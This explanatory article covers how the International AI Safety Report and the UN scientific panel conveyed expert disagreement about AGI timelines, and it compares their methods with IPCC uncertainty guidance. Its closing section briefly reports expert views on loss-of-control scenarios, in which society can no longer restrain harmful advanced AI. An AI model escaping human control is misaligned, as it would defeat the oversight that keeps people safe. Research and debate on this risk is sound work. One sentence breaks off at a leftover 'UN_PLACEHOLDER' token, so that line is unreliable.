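# How international scientific assessments of AI told governments about expert disagreement over AGI timelines

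## What are these assessments, and what were they asked to tell governments?

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts, working under a mandate from governments, judge the state of knowledge on a subject without recommending policy. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body. Since November 2023, governments have commissioned two series of similar reports on artificial intelligence. One began at a summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park and is now called the International AI Safety Report. The other belongs to the United Nations, whose General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts in 2025. AI researchers disagree a great deal about how fast the abilities of AI systems will grow and when, if ever, those systems will match people across the board, and both series had to cover these questions.

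### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a possible future AI system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024) defined AGI in nearly these words, mainly to distinguish it from the report's subject, general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI is a much weaker concept, covering any AI that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, counted as general-purpose AI. So did AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, because a system could qualify by doing many different tasks within a single domain.

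That choice of subject let the experts describe recent progress and the outlook for the next few years without first agreeing on what AGI is. Definitions vary, and they affect forecasts. Someone who defines AGI as software that does most office work as well as a typical professional will give an earlier date than someone who also requires it to do original science. Forecasts that don't define AGI are therefore hard to compare with others.

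An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, given as a date or as probabilities over dates. A forecaster might name 2035, or might give a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045. Probabilities are more useful to an official because they show how unsure the forecaster is. A capability trajectory is the expected path of AI abilities over the coming years, whether slow, steady or accelerating. Describing a trajectory doesn't require deciding what counts as AGI, so two experts can expect the same trajectory and still disagree about the timeline because they disagree about how capable AI must be to qualify as AGI.

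A common measure of AI progress is a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate. A system that finishes one-hour tasks half the time will have a shorter time horizon if the tester requires it to succeed 80% of the time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN group of 40, cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Going from one hour to a 40-hour working week takes a little over five doublings, or about 21 months at the fast rate and 37 at the slow one. Neither figure is an AGI timeline, because a system could complete week-long programming jobs and still fail at many other tasks.

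An official needs some view of the timeline, even a vague one, to decide how soon to build institutions, how much to spend on them and whether to wait. If systems close to AGI are likely within five years, a government that wants to test them has to hire testers now. If they are forty years off, the same money may do more good against fraud or biased hiring software. Waiting does little harm if progress is slow but could do a lot if it is fast. The UN panel described this as an "evidence dilemma", because acting early means acting on weak evidence, while waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late.

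Institutions also take time to build. World leaders approved a UN scientific panel in principle in September 2024, and the General Assembly appointed its members seventeen months later, in February 2026. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows five- to nineteenfold in that time.

Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues observed that differing views on the risks of AI often stem from differing expectations about how quickly capabilities will advance, what society will do to limit the risks, and how well those efforts will work. When an official hears two experts disagree about the danger of losing control over AI, their underlying disagreement may be about how soon advanced capabilities will arrive.

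### The series that began at Bletchley

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the participating countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, a loose term for the most capable models of the day. The UK, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the main prize in computing. Under the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), his team was to summarise the best existing research "rather than producing new material" and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. On a plain reading, the team could report AGI forecasts that other people had published, but was not commissioned to poll experts and produce its own.

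Working rules followed in February 2024, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The UK government said at the time that it had drawn on best practice in initiatives such as the IPCC. The rules assigned three groups to the work, besides a secretariat that the UK supplied:

- The Expert Advisory Panel consisted of people whom the invited governments and the UN nominated. They commented on drafts and did not write them.
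- The writing group drafted the text. Bengio chose its members.
- The senior advisers, also Bengio's choice, gave the writers direction and support.

Bengio had the final say on the scope, the choice of writers, and the content, including the final wording. He and the secretariat were to seek consensus in the advisory panel. If they could not reach it, he would decide, and panel members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rule most relevant to AGI timelines required the writers to state clearly where experts agree, to acknowledge where and why the wider expert community disagrees, and to present that debate objectively. The rules did not specify how to do this, whether by counting how many experts held each view, quoting probabilities, or writing that some experts think one thing and some another.

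The first product was an interim report, published in May 2024. It is the same document as the "State of the Science" report, which the organisers renamed between commission and publication. DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* reproduces a release that shows the change, and the secretariat's email address in the interim report still contained the words "State of Science". About 75 experts contributed, including nominees of 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The writing group had sixteen people. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was lead writer, and Sören Mindermann of Mila, Bengio's institute in Montréal, was scientific lead.

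By then the subject had narrowed from "frontier AI" to general-purpose AI, which the report attributes to the short time for writing and to progress having been fastest there. A disclaimer says that the report does not represent the views of the chair or of any other individual or government involved, but that the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. The text therefore can't be taken as Bengio's own view of AGI timelines, even though the rules gave him control of the wording.

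The first full version followed in January 2025 under a new title, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that also works on AI policy, had joined the nominating bodies, and Bengio and colleagues reported 100 contributors. The team presented the report the next month at a meeting of ministers and company heads in Paris. According to the UK government, neither industry nor government influenced the content, though the secretariat collected comments from companies and civil society groups, which the writers used where they saw a need.

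A year is a long time between reports on AI, so the team issued shorter Key Updates in late 2025. The second covered, among other things, how companies manage risk. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reports that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were less than a year behind the industry leaders, and that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, though the frameworks' effect was uncertain.

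The second full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. Twenty-nine nations, one fewer than before, nominated panel members, as did the UN, the OECD and the EU. More than 100 experts took part. Both the interim report and the 2026 report state that the independent experts, led by the chair, "collectively had full discretion" over the content. This statement is compatible with the 2024 rules, which applied to the interim report and the first full report, but it leaves out how much of that discretion the rules gave to one person.

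### The United Nations series

The UN started its own effort at almost the same time. Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months from 26 October 2023, and asked it to analyse the international governance of AI and make recommendations. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, he chose its 39 members, from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations, and they served in a personal capacity. Their purpose was to advise on policy, so their work was not a scientific assessment by the definition above. The two efforts were still meant to fit together, as the UK had promised in 2023 that the Bletchley report would inform the Advisory Body.

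The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI issued an interim report in December 2023 and its final report, "Governing AI for Humanity", on 19 September 2024. The first of its seven recommendations was to create an international scientific panel. In a slide summary of its work, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body proposed that the panel write annual reports on "AI-related capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties". Three days after the final report, heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and committed themselves to creating the panel. The Compact describes the panel's assessments as covering impact, risk and opportunity, but omits the words "capabilities" and "uncertainties".

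They did not come back when the Assembly settled the details on 26 August 2025. In resolution 79/325, the UN_PLACEHOLDER

In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states asked for one annual summary report on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and drawn from existing research. They excluded military uses, did not mention expert disagreement, AGI or forecasts, and set no procedure for recording dissent. These omissions don't necessarily put those topics outside the panel's mandate, since a panel can hardly assess risks without some view of capabilities, and the members later described their mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreements.

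More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for membership through an open call in the autumn of 2025. Guterres recommended 40 of them, with no more than two from any one country, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The Inquirer reported that the United States objected, saying that it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies and that the selection had not been transparent. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

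They published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months later, and the first comprehensive one is due in 2027. The panel wrote the text itself. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, UN staff support the work but do not direct it, and the findings need no UN approval. The report represents a "broad consensus" of the members, none of whom has to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that the panel had deliberately required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This requirement differs from Bengio's duty in the other series, which is to set out the debate. A statement that experts disagree could easily meet the consensus requirement, but a particular date for AGI probably could not.

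| Body | Who chose the people | Who wrote | Who had the last word | Policy recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (interim 2024; full 2025 and 2026) | Governments and international bodies nominated the advisory panel; the chair chose the writers | The writing group, with comments from the panel | The chair, under the 2024 rules | Forbidden |
| UN High-level Advisory Body (2023–2024) | The Secretary-General | The 39 members | The members | Requested |
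| UN Scientific Panel (appointed 2026) | The Secretary-General proposed, the General Assembly appointed | The 40 members | The members, by broad consensus | Forbidden |

The ban on recommendations covers only the reports, so the people who present them can still give advice. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an essay on the interim report, Bengio urged societies to use their power over AI's direction as soon as possible, "given the uncertain timeline to human-level AI systems". Guterres told governments not to wait when he spoke at the launch of the UN panel's report.

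Bengio is the most visible of several links between the two series. Hoda Heidari, who helped write the interim report, sits on the UN panel. So do Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the earlier advisory panel, and Teresa Ludermir, one of the senior advisers. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee in 2024, now coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. The two groups also define general-purpose AI in almost the same words. The UN panel has 40 members and differs greatly from the older team, but the two groups are not wholly independent, so agreement between the two series about the future of AI is weaker evidence than it would be if they were.

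## How does the climate panel report uncertainty, and what did the AI assessments borrow?

Bengio wrote in 2024 that the IPCC had inspired his report. By then, IPCC authors had followed written guidance on uncertainty for more than twenty years, since the panel's third assessment. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) drew up the rules for the fifth assessment in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, and the IPCC kept the same steps for the sixth. Janzwood points out in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the IPCC had not changed the rules since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied them inconsistently and that the scales were hard to tell apart.

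### Confidence and likelihood

Authors tell readers how sure they are in two main ways. Confidence is a judgement, in words, of how well the evidence supports a finding. Likelihood is the probability that something has happened or will happen. A doctor may know from large trials that a drug helps 30% of patients. If a new drug has helped three of the first ten people to take it, her best estimate is also 30%, but she should have far less confidence in that estimate. Both measures use calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary in which each word has a published meaning.

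To settle on a confidence level, a chapter's authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. The evidence rating takes in type, amount, quality and consistency, and is highest when several independent lines of good research point the same way. The authors then pick one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. No formula connects the ratings to the level, so two careful teams could choose differently, though confidence should rise with both ratings. Sometimes authors may print only the two ratings, which Mastrandrea and colleagues call summary terms. The grid of options looks like this:

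| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise summary terms | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise summary terms | Confidence or likelihood |
| Medium agreement | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise summary terms |
| Low agreement | Summary terms only | No explicit rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise summary terms |

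The likelihood scale gives each term a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both likely and very likely. Authors who can give a narrower range in figures should do that instead, partly because readers may interpret the words differently when the stakes are high.

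Authors can base a likelihood on statistics, model runs or a structured survey of experts, but they should have high or very high confidence in any likelihood they give for an event. If they know only which way a quantity will move, or only its order of magnitude, they can state their confidence but not a likelihood. If the quantity is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are poorly known or impossible to measure, they cannot state a confidence level either. Instead, they rate the evidence and the agreement and explain what drives the outcome. They cannot use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

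### Would the method have produced a number for AGI?

Suppose a chapter team has to assess the claim "AGI will arrive by 2030". The team would first have to define the claim precisely, because it can't assign a confidence level to an ambiguous quantity. It might use the interim report's definition of AGI and set the deadline at the end of 2030. It would still need to set a threshold for "almost all" in that definition and choose a test to show whether a system had passed it.

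The team would then rate the evidence. There is plenty, including many published forecasts and trends in computing power, test scores and the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. But the trends measure something much narrower than AGI, and no accepted theory predicts how long those tasks must get before a system can match people at nearly everything. The forecasts are only partly independent evidence, because forecasters look at the same trends. A strict team would probably rate the evidence as limited and a generous one as medium. Both would rate agreement as low, since experts disagree widely about AGI timelines.

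With limited evidence and low agreement, the rules allow only summary terms for the evidence and agreement. The published sentence might read: "AGI, as defined in this chapter, will exist by the end of 2030 (limited evidence, low agreement)." The chapter would also have to include an explanation of what drives the outcome. Bengio's 2024 essay could be a starting point for that explanation. He wrote that the trends could plateau at any moment, or accelerate if AI becomes a tool for AI research.

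The generous team's rating falls in a cell with no explicit rule, and the team might choose "low confidence". Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern, which would surely include AGI, and want authors to explain carefully why they present them. Neither team could attach a probability, so neither could offer reassurance by calling AGI by 2030 "unlikely". That would require high confidence that the chance is no more than about a third.

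The guidance lets authors publish a probability distribution from a formal survey of experts, but only if they have high or very high confidence in it, and they would need good reason to think that the respondents can predict AGI at all. It would be easier to report the survey result as a finding about what researchers believe. A team could check a statement such as "The median respondent in this survey gave AGI by 2030 a 15% chance" (an invented figure), and officials would get a number without the team endorsing it.

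The IPCC's method would most likely not have led the panel to give its own probability for AGI by 2030, but the panel would still have had to address the subject. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage teams to describe unlikely outcomes with large consequences, in words if they have no figures. Teams can also assess conditional claims in two parts. They might have high confidence that AI will be able to do week-long programming jobs if the present trend holds for three more years, but only medium confidence that the trend will hold.

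Summary terms lose a lot of information, though. If half of a team put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 5% and the other half put it at 60%, their report would say "limited evidence, low agreement". So would the report of a team in which nobody was willing to guess. An official deciding whether to hire testers this year would want to know which team had written it. The guidance partly addresses this by telling authors to decide early where a chapter should describe a range of views instead of a single collective one. It also suggests that members write down their own estimates before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

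### Approval by governments

Under the climate panel's procedure, governments would have to accept the team's sentence before it could appear in the summary that ministers read. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School, describes this procedure. Scientists write long chapters based on peer-reviewed research, and representatives of 195 member states then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government that opposed new rules on AI could object to any mention of 2030, and one that wanted a bigger testing budget could ask for stronger wording.

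Governments find it hard to disown a text they have approved, and Pouget and colleagues credit the approval procedure with carrying IPCC findings directly into national and international policy. But the procedure is slow, with a full assessment typically taking five to seven years. It also risks distorting the content, and they mention accusations that the IPCC made its predictions of climate impacts too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

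Governments have recently fought even over the schedule for the seventh assessment. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* describes entrenched positions on when it should appear, a question that the delegation of Antigua and Barbuda called typically procedural. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* reports contentious debates at every session of the current cycle.

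### The ice sheets, and "least drama"

The best-known complaint about the IPCC's search for consensus concerns sea level. In the years before the fourth assessment of 2007, researchers saw parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than their computer models had simulated. The IPCC's authors had to decide what to do about a process that might raise the sea a great deal and that their models could not reproduce. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, list four options that were open to them:

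- use the models anyway and explain their limits;
- publish several rough estimates and discuss how credible each was;
- call the total a probable lower bound;
- estimate what they could calculate well, and assume that the flow of the ice would stay much as it was.

They chose the last and published a range of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The text explained what the range left out, but many readers missed it. Stefan (2007) complained about articles reporting that the IPCC had cut its projection from 88 centimetres to 59, in *The IPCC sea level numbers*, a post on a blog by climate scientists.

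*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that governments now needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than they needed consensus, because consensus draws attention to the expected outcome and policymakers become anchored to any figure attached to it. In extracts reprinted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, the paper pointed out that the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise was narrower than the previous one and had a lower upper limit, although scientists had just learned how little they understood about ice. The 2001 summary had given a figure for what West Antarctica might contribute after 2100, but the 2007 summary did not mention the ice sheet, which holds enough water to raise the sea by about five metres. The paper added that the IPCC could have asked experts for their estimates in a structured way.

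Solomon and colleagues (2008) defended the IPCC in *A closer look at the IPCC report*, accusing its critics of "several misleading statements". According to a summary by Skeptical Science, a website on climate research, they argued that the report had openly stated that scientists could not agree on how much fast ice loss might add to sea-level rise. In *Response*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) did not accept that a sentence in the text made up for a number in a table. People went on quoting 59 centimetres as the maximum without the caveat.

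Both sides had a point. IPCC authors told Brysse and colleagues in interviews that they had made the best judgement they could with the information available. This is plausible, because much of the relevant research had not yet been peer reviewed. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, blamed the missing projection partly on new knowledge and partly on how the IPCC had selected its authors and how they worked together.

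The next assessment did address the extra ice loss. It stated with medium confidence that this loss would add no more than several tenths of a metre to sea level this century, but said there was too little evidence to give probabilities for particular levels above its "likely" range. Church, Clark and colleagues, who had worked on the chapter, then had to explain in a letter to *Science* that the top of that range was not a worst case.

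An AI panel faces much the same choice. Readers are likely to remember a doubling time for the length of software tasks and forget a warning that the trend might break. The structured survey that Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted also seems to have been outside the remit of Bengio's team.

Brysse and colleagues argued more broadly that science rewards restraint, so scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one, and their errors tend to be on the mild side. They called this "erring on the side of least drama". Their main evidence was a comparison of old projections with later measurements. In 2001 the IPCC had projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but the measured rate between 1993 and 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. None of the IPCC's projections had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release.

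They also described a false alarm from February 1992, when NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A spokesman promised no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that for many climate scenarios the scientists' own best guesses had been worse than those the IPCC printed.

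The record is more mixed than the thesis suggests. Brysse and colleagues report that the IPCC's first assessment projected more warming and a faster rise in sea level than occurred, and that its later temperature projections were about right. They concede that they had few cases and that each might have other causes. A writer at RealClimate (2019), which had also carried Stefan's post, was unconvinced and attributed the same examples to scientists' preference for quantities they can calculate over those they can only reason about. That explanation fits the ice sheets at least as well, since the IPCC's authors kept the terms they could model and left out the one they couldn't. The critical papers also came from a small, overlapping group. Oppenheimer co-wrote all three, and Oreskes and O'Reilly co-wrote two.

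They wrote that refusing to give an estimate at all "might be considered the ultimate version of under-prediction". That criticism is fair for the ice sheets, where the omission lowered the published total. It is less clearly fair for AGI, because a panel that gives no date is not predicting a late one, and its readers may keep whatever date they already had in mind.

Some philosophers also object that assessments built on consensus hide legitimate disagreement among scientists, an argument that Mike Hulme's chapter *Scientific Consensus-Seeking* cites from Beatty and Moore (2010). If they are right, consensus is a worse fit for AGI timelines than for most of climate science, because the disagreement is a large part of what officials need to know.

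### What the AI assessments took over

| Feature | IPCC | AI assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Published research, mainly peer-reviewed | Published research, some of it not peer-reviewed |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Role of governments | Representatives approve the summary line by line | They nominate advisers (International AI Safety Report) or appoint the members (UN Scientific Panel), and approve no text |
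| Words for certainty | Published scales | No scale in the founding rules of either series |
| Time for a full assessment | Five to seven years | About a year |

Of the differences between the AI assessments and the IPCC's, speed is the easiest to defend. The IPCC's last two cycles took about six and a half years each. At the slower of the two rates that the UN panel cited, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow more than 2,000-fold in that time, if the trend held. A panel that worked at the IPCC's pace would be describing systems that nobody used any more. But working faster lowers the quality of the evidence. Pouget and colleagues note that AI researchers publish much of their best work outside peer review, and that companies keep much of the newest data to themselves. By the IPCC's standards, these practices would lower the rating of many findings about AI even if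 nobody disagreed with them.

People have disagreed for years about whether AI needs its own IPCC. Pouget and colleagues thought no single body could do the whole job, because governments accept findings they have helped to write, but drafting with governments is slow and can weaken the findings. They proposed two bodies. Scientists and governments would write broad reports together at the UN over several years, much as the IPCC does, while independent scientists elsewhere would report every year on the risks of advanced AI.

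They wanted the independent body partly because of forecasts. They argued that governments involved in the drafting could easily politicise predictions and scenarios, and that scientists working alone would be freer to publish them. The sea-level case supports this only in part. Politics may well distort forecasts, but according to accounts of how the 2007 range came about, scientists decided on it long before government delegates saw the summary, so excluding governments from the drafting would not have given them a better estimate.

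The proposal also acknowledged that later attempts to copy the IPCC had not gained the same standing, and that the IPCC itself had become more politicised. It considered looser models, including the UN committee on the effects of radiation, whose scientists consult governments but don't need their approval. It said this approach would probably work less well for AI, because radiation science is relatively stable and AI is tied up with money and security.

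Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led process at the UN might dilute its statements about risk and still lack the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings. The UN nevertheless chose something close to that. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes an arduous negotiation, led by Costa Rica and Spain, in which member states settled the new panel's terms. They left the findings to the experts.

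The International AI Safety Report is closer to their plan for an annual independent report, though they criticized its interim edition because the UK alone had set the procedures, including giving the chair the final say, and most of the few dozen countries involved were rich. Ireland's nominee recorded a short dissent calling the general tone "excessively negative", an objection to the report's balance more than to any forecast.

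The founding rules of both series lack a scale of words for uncertainty. Neither speed nor independence explains this, because authors can adopt a scale in an afternoon without asking any government. The IPCC's terms would suit plenty of narrow claims, such as whether AI systems will complete longer software tasks next year than this year, though the organisers may have thought a scale pointless because so many claims about future AI would be rated "limited evidence, low agreement". Without a scale, a reader who finds "likely" or "could" in an AI assessment has no published range to look up, and two contributors can approve the same sentence with different probabilities in mind.

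## How did the interim report of May 2024 describe the disagreement over future progress?

Bengio's writing group set AGI aside in the introduction to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim report of May 2024. They noted in the glossary that several companies say they aim to build AGI, although the term has no precise, agreed definition. They asked how fast general-purpose AI would improve but did not address when AGI would arrive.

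The writers returned to human-level AI at least twice without calling it AGI. In the section on future progress, they reported that some researchers think AI could reach "a broadly human level or beyond, for most cognitive tasks". In the section on jobs, they found "some support" for extremely rapid advances, possibly including systems that match human experts at almost any cognitive task. Both descriptions come close to their own definition of AGI, and one of the economics papers they cited on the subject is titled *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. The jobs section refers readers to a passage on algorithms for more detail, but that passage doesn't discuss human-level systems. The executive summary mentions neither AGI nor human-level AI, so an official who read only the summary would not have learned that some researchers thought current methods could lead to it.

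### Slow, rapid or extremely rapid

The interim report's main statement about the future is that experts "variously support the possibility" that general-purpose AI will improve slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. This statement appears in the executive summary and again at the start of the section on future progress. The report does not define the three speeds. It repeatedly calls recent progress rapid, so "rapidly" probably means that progress continues at its recent pace, "slowly" that it slows down and "extremely rapidly" that it accelerates.

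An expert can support a possibility while thinking it unlikely. Suppose one researcher gives slow progress a 70% chance, rapid progress 25% and extremely rapid progress 5%, while a colleague gives them 5%, 25% and 70%. Both support the possibility of all three. The report's sentence would therefore be true whether the field was evenly split between these two views or everyone shared the first researcher's odds.

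The highlights on the summary's first page contain a stronger contrast. Some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". An official learns more from this, because the first group has named the outcome it expects. The second group is much broader, since it includes both people who put the chance of extremely rapid progress at 5% and people who put it at 80%. The researcher with the 70% estimate for slow progress could belong to both groups. Experts who expected the recent pace to continue don't appear in the contrast.

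The section on future progress does not quite support the highlights. It cites no one who forecasts that a slowdown is by far the most likely outcome. The sceptics it cites argue that current systems lack something essential, which is a reason to expect a slowdown but not a forecast of one. The section also describes the opposing views as "not necessarily incompatible", which the summary leaves out. The disagreement therefore looks sharper in the summary than in the section.

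Neither the summary nor the section gives a probability for any of the three speeds, a year for human-level AI, or a count of the experts on each side. The section on loss of control cites a survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace and colleagues (2024), but the report does not quote its figures. The survey is one of three sources for the statement that "a subset of researchers" now expect advanced AI agents sooner than before.

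The interim report's standards for sources don't explain the omission. The report accepted work without peer review, but looked for sources that made an original contribution, engaged with earlier research, answered objections in good faith, were open about their methods and limits, and had influence among scientists. A prediction in a company head's speech would fail most of these tests, but a well-documented survey could pass them all, and this one had already been judged fit to cite.

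The interim report also indicated roughly how common different views were on other subjects. On the economy, it said that "many economists" expected modest effects over the next decade, that "some" expected substantial effects within five to ten years, and that economists regarded a collapse in the demand for labour as "relatively fringe". On the pace of AI itself, it referred only to "some" and "others", which did not tell officials which view was more common.

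### Would more computing power be enough?

Section 2.4, on future progress, divides the dispute into three questions. The first is whether AI will continue to improve quickly if developers keep "scaling", which means training models with ever more computing power and data. The report says the answer depends largely on how people interpret past progress.

Some researchers thought that scaling had already brought real gains in understanding and reasoning, and that much more computing power and perhaps a few moderately new ideas could take AI to a broadly human level. Earlier parts of the report contain evidence for this view. AI systems at first did badly on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, but two years after the test's release GPT-4 scored 42.5%. Later work with the same model raised that to 84.3%, close to the score of expert human testers. Researchers had also found scaling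 laws, formulas that relate a model's size, data and computing power to how well it predicts the next word of a text.

Scaling laws are patterns in past results, and nothing guarantees that they will hold for much larger models. They also predict overall performance better than particular skills. For example, only language models above a certain size could add large numbers when told to work step by step. Researchers disputed whether such skills appear suddenly or only seem to because of how people measure them. If they do appear suddenly, a forecaster who knew the next model's exact size still couldn't list what it would be able to do.

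The sceptics argued that systems built in the current way lack causal reasoning, common sense, the ability to form abstractions from little data, and a flexible model of the world. They argued that more computing power would not supply these, so human-level AI would need major conceptual breakthroughs. The interim report described such breakthroughs as rare and unpredictable, and added that developers might be slow to adopt one because their equipment and habits suit existing methods. It said a necessary breakthrough "could take many years", which is the closest the section comes to a timeline for human-level AI and reflects only the sceptics' view.

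The sceptics also had evidence. A model that has learned the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" may still be unable to say who the ninth Chancellor was. Some high test scores were misleading because developers had accidentally trained models on the answers.

For the view that scaling might lead to human-level AI, the section cites a single paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). Bengio, who chaired the report, was the paper's first author, and his co-authors included Mindermann, the report's scientific coordinator, and four of its senior advisers. Bengio was therefore a party to the dispute he was overseeing, and readers had to check the reference list to find out. For the sceptics, the section cites five works, by Judea Pearl, Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell and their co-authors. Three of the five came out before ChatGPT, which weakens them as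 evidence about the models of 2024, though one of Mitchell's papers tested GPT-4 directly. The sceptics got more space than Bengio's side, so there is little sign that he used his position to favour his own view.

The interim report ends this discussion by saying that the two views may be compatible. It points out that AI systems reasoned less well than most people and that each generation was better than the last. Both statements can be true, but they describe the present. The two camps still disagreed about whether scaling, with moderate improvements, would be enough to reach human level, and they could not both be right about that.

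### Could developers keep scaling?

The second question was whether supply constraints would stop the growth in computing power used to train leading models. That computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, and the interim report considered four possible constraints.

| Resource | Reasons to think growth could continue | Reasons to think it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Large technology companies had the cash to scale the latest training runs by 100 to 1,000 times | Growth beyond that might be harder to finance |
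| Data | Training on the same text four times helps roughly as much as having four times the text; developers can also add code, images or AI-generated text | Good online text might run short by 2030; further repeats help less, and AI-generated text may help less than real text |
| Electricity | One provider had bought a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply, enough for a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's | Grid upgrades are slow, and AI might use at least 70 terawatt-hours in 2026, about as much as Austria |
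| Chips | Production was rising, and most of the growth had come from using more chips, not better ones | A new chip factory takes three to five years to build |

The interim report did not calculate how long the trend could last, but its figures allow a rough estimate. At fourfold growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years and a thousandfold increase takes five. If funding were the only limit, the trend could therefore have continued until about 2027 to 2029, or longer if computing became cheaper. Data appears to be a tighter limit, because training datasets were growing 2.5-fold a year and using every text four times would cover only about eighteen months of that growth.

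The interim report made one dated projection: if recent trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times the computing power of the largest models published in 2023, using methods 3 to 20 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these ranges give a 120-fold to 2,000-fold increase in effective computing power. This is the section's most precise statement about the future, but it covers the inputs to AI systems rather than their capabilities, so the sceptics could have accepted every figure and still expected little progress on causal reasoning.

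### Would better methods add speed?

The third question is about algorithms, the methods developers use to train and run models. Most of the evidence pointed to further gains. In language modelling, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with no sign of slowing. Developers could also improve a model cheaply after its main training, for instance by letting it use other software or choose the best of several answers. Some of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training would have, and a few raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have.

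The interim report gave fewer reasons for caution. It said that returns might diminish soon and that a shortage of chips or data might slow the search for new techniques. In an earlier section, it noted that the field had seen few major conceptual advances in recent years. Most leading systems still used the transformer, a design from 2017.

The section ended with the use of AI to build AI. Developers were already using language models to write code, select training data and replace some human feedback. If AI could take over much of this research, each improvement might speed up the next, which is probably the most important argument for expecting extremely rapid progress. The interim report gave the subject one short paragraph and did not explain this feedback loop. It said only that the effect on AI research becomes harder to predict as systems grow more capable. An official could finish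 the section with a much better idea of why some experts expected a slowdown than of why others expected an acceleration.

Bengio wrote in his foreword that "dissecting these differences" among experts would help governments to make informed policy. The three questions dissect the differences quite well for two of the possible futures. They also give officials things to watch, such as spending on data centres or whether new models reason better about causes. But the report gave no weights to the positions, so officials could not tell whether a given position was common or rare.

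### Loss of control and timing

Timing comes up again in the section on loss of control, which covers scenarios where society can no longer restrain advanced AI systems even when they are clearly doing harm. The interim report found broad agreement that the systems of 2024 were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of this kind. It reported three positions on future systems: that loss of control is implausible, that it is likely, and that it is unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

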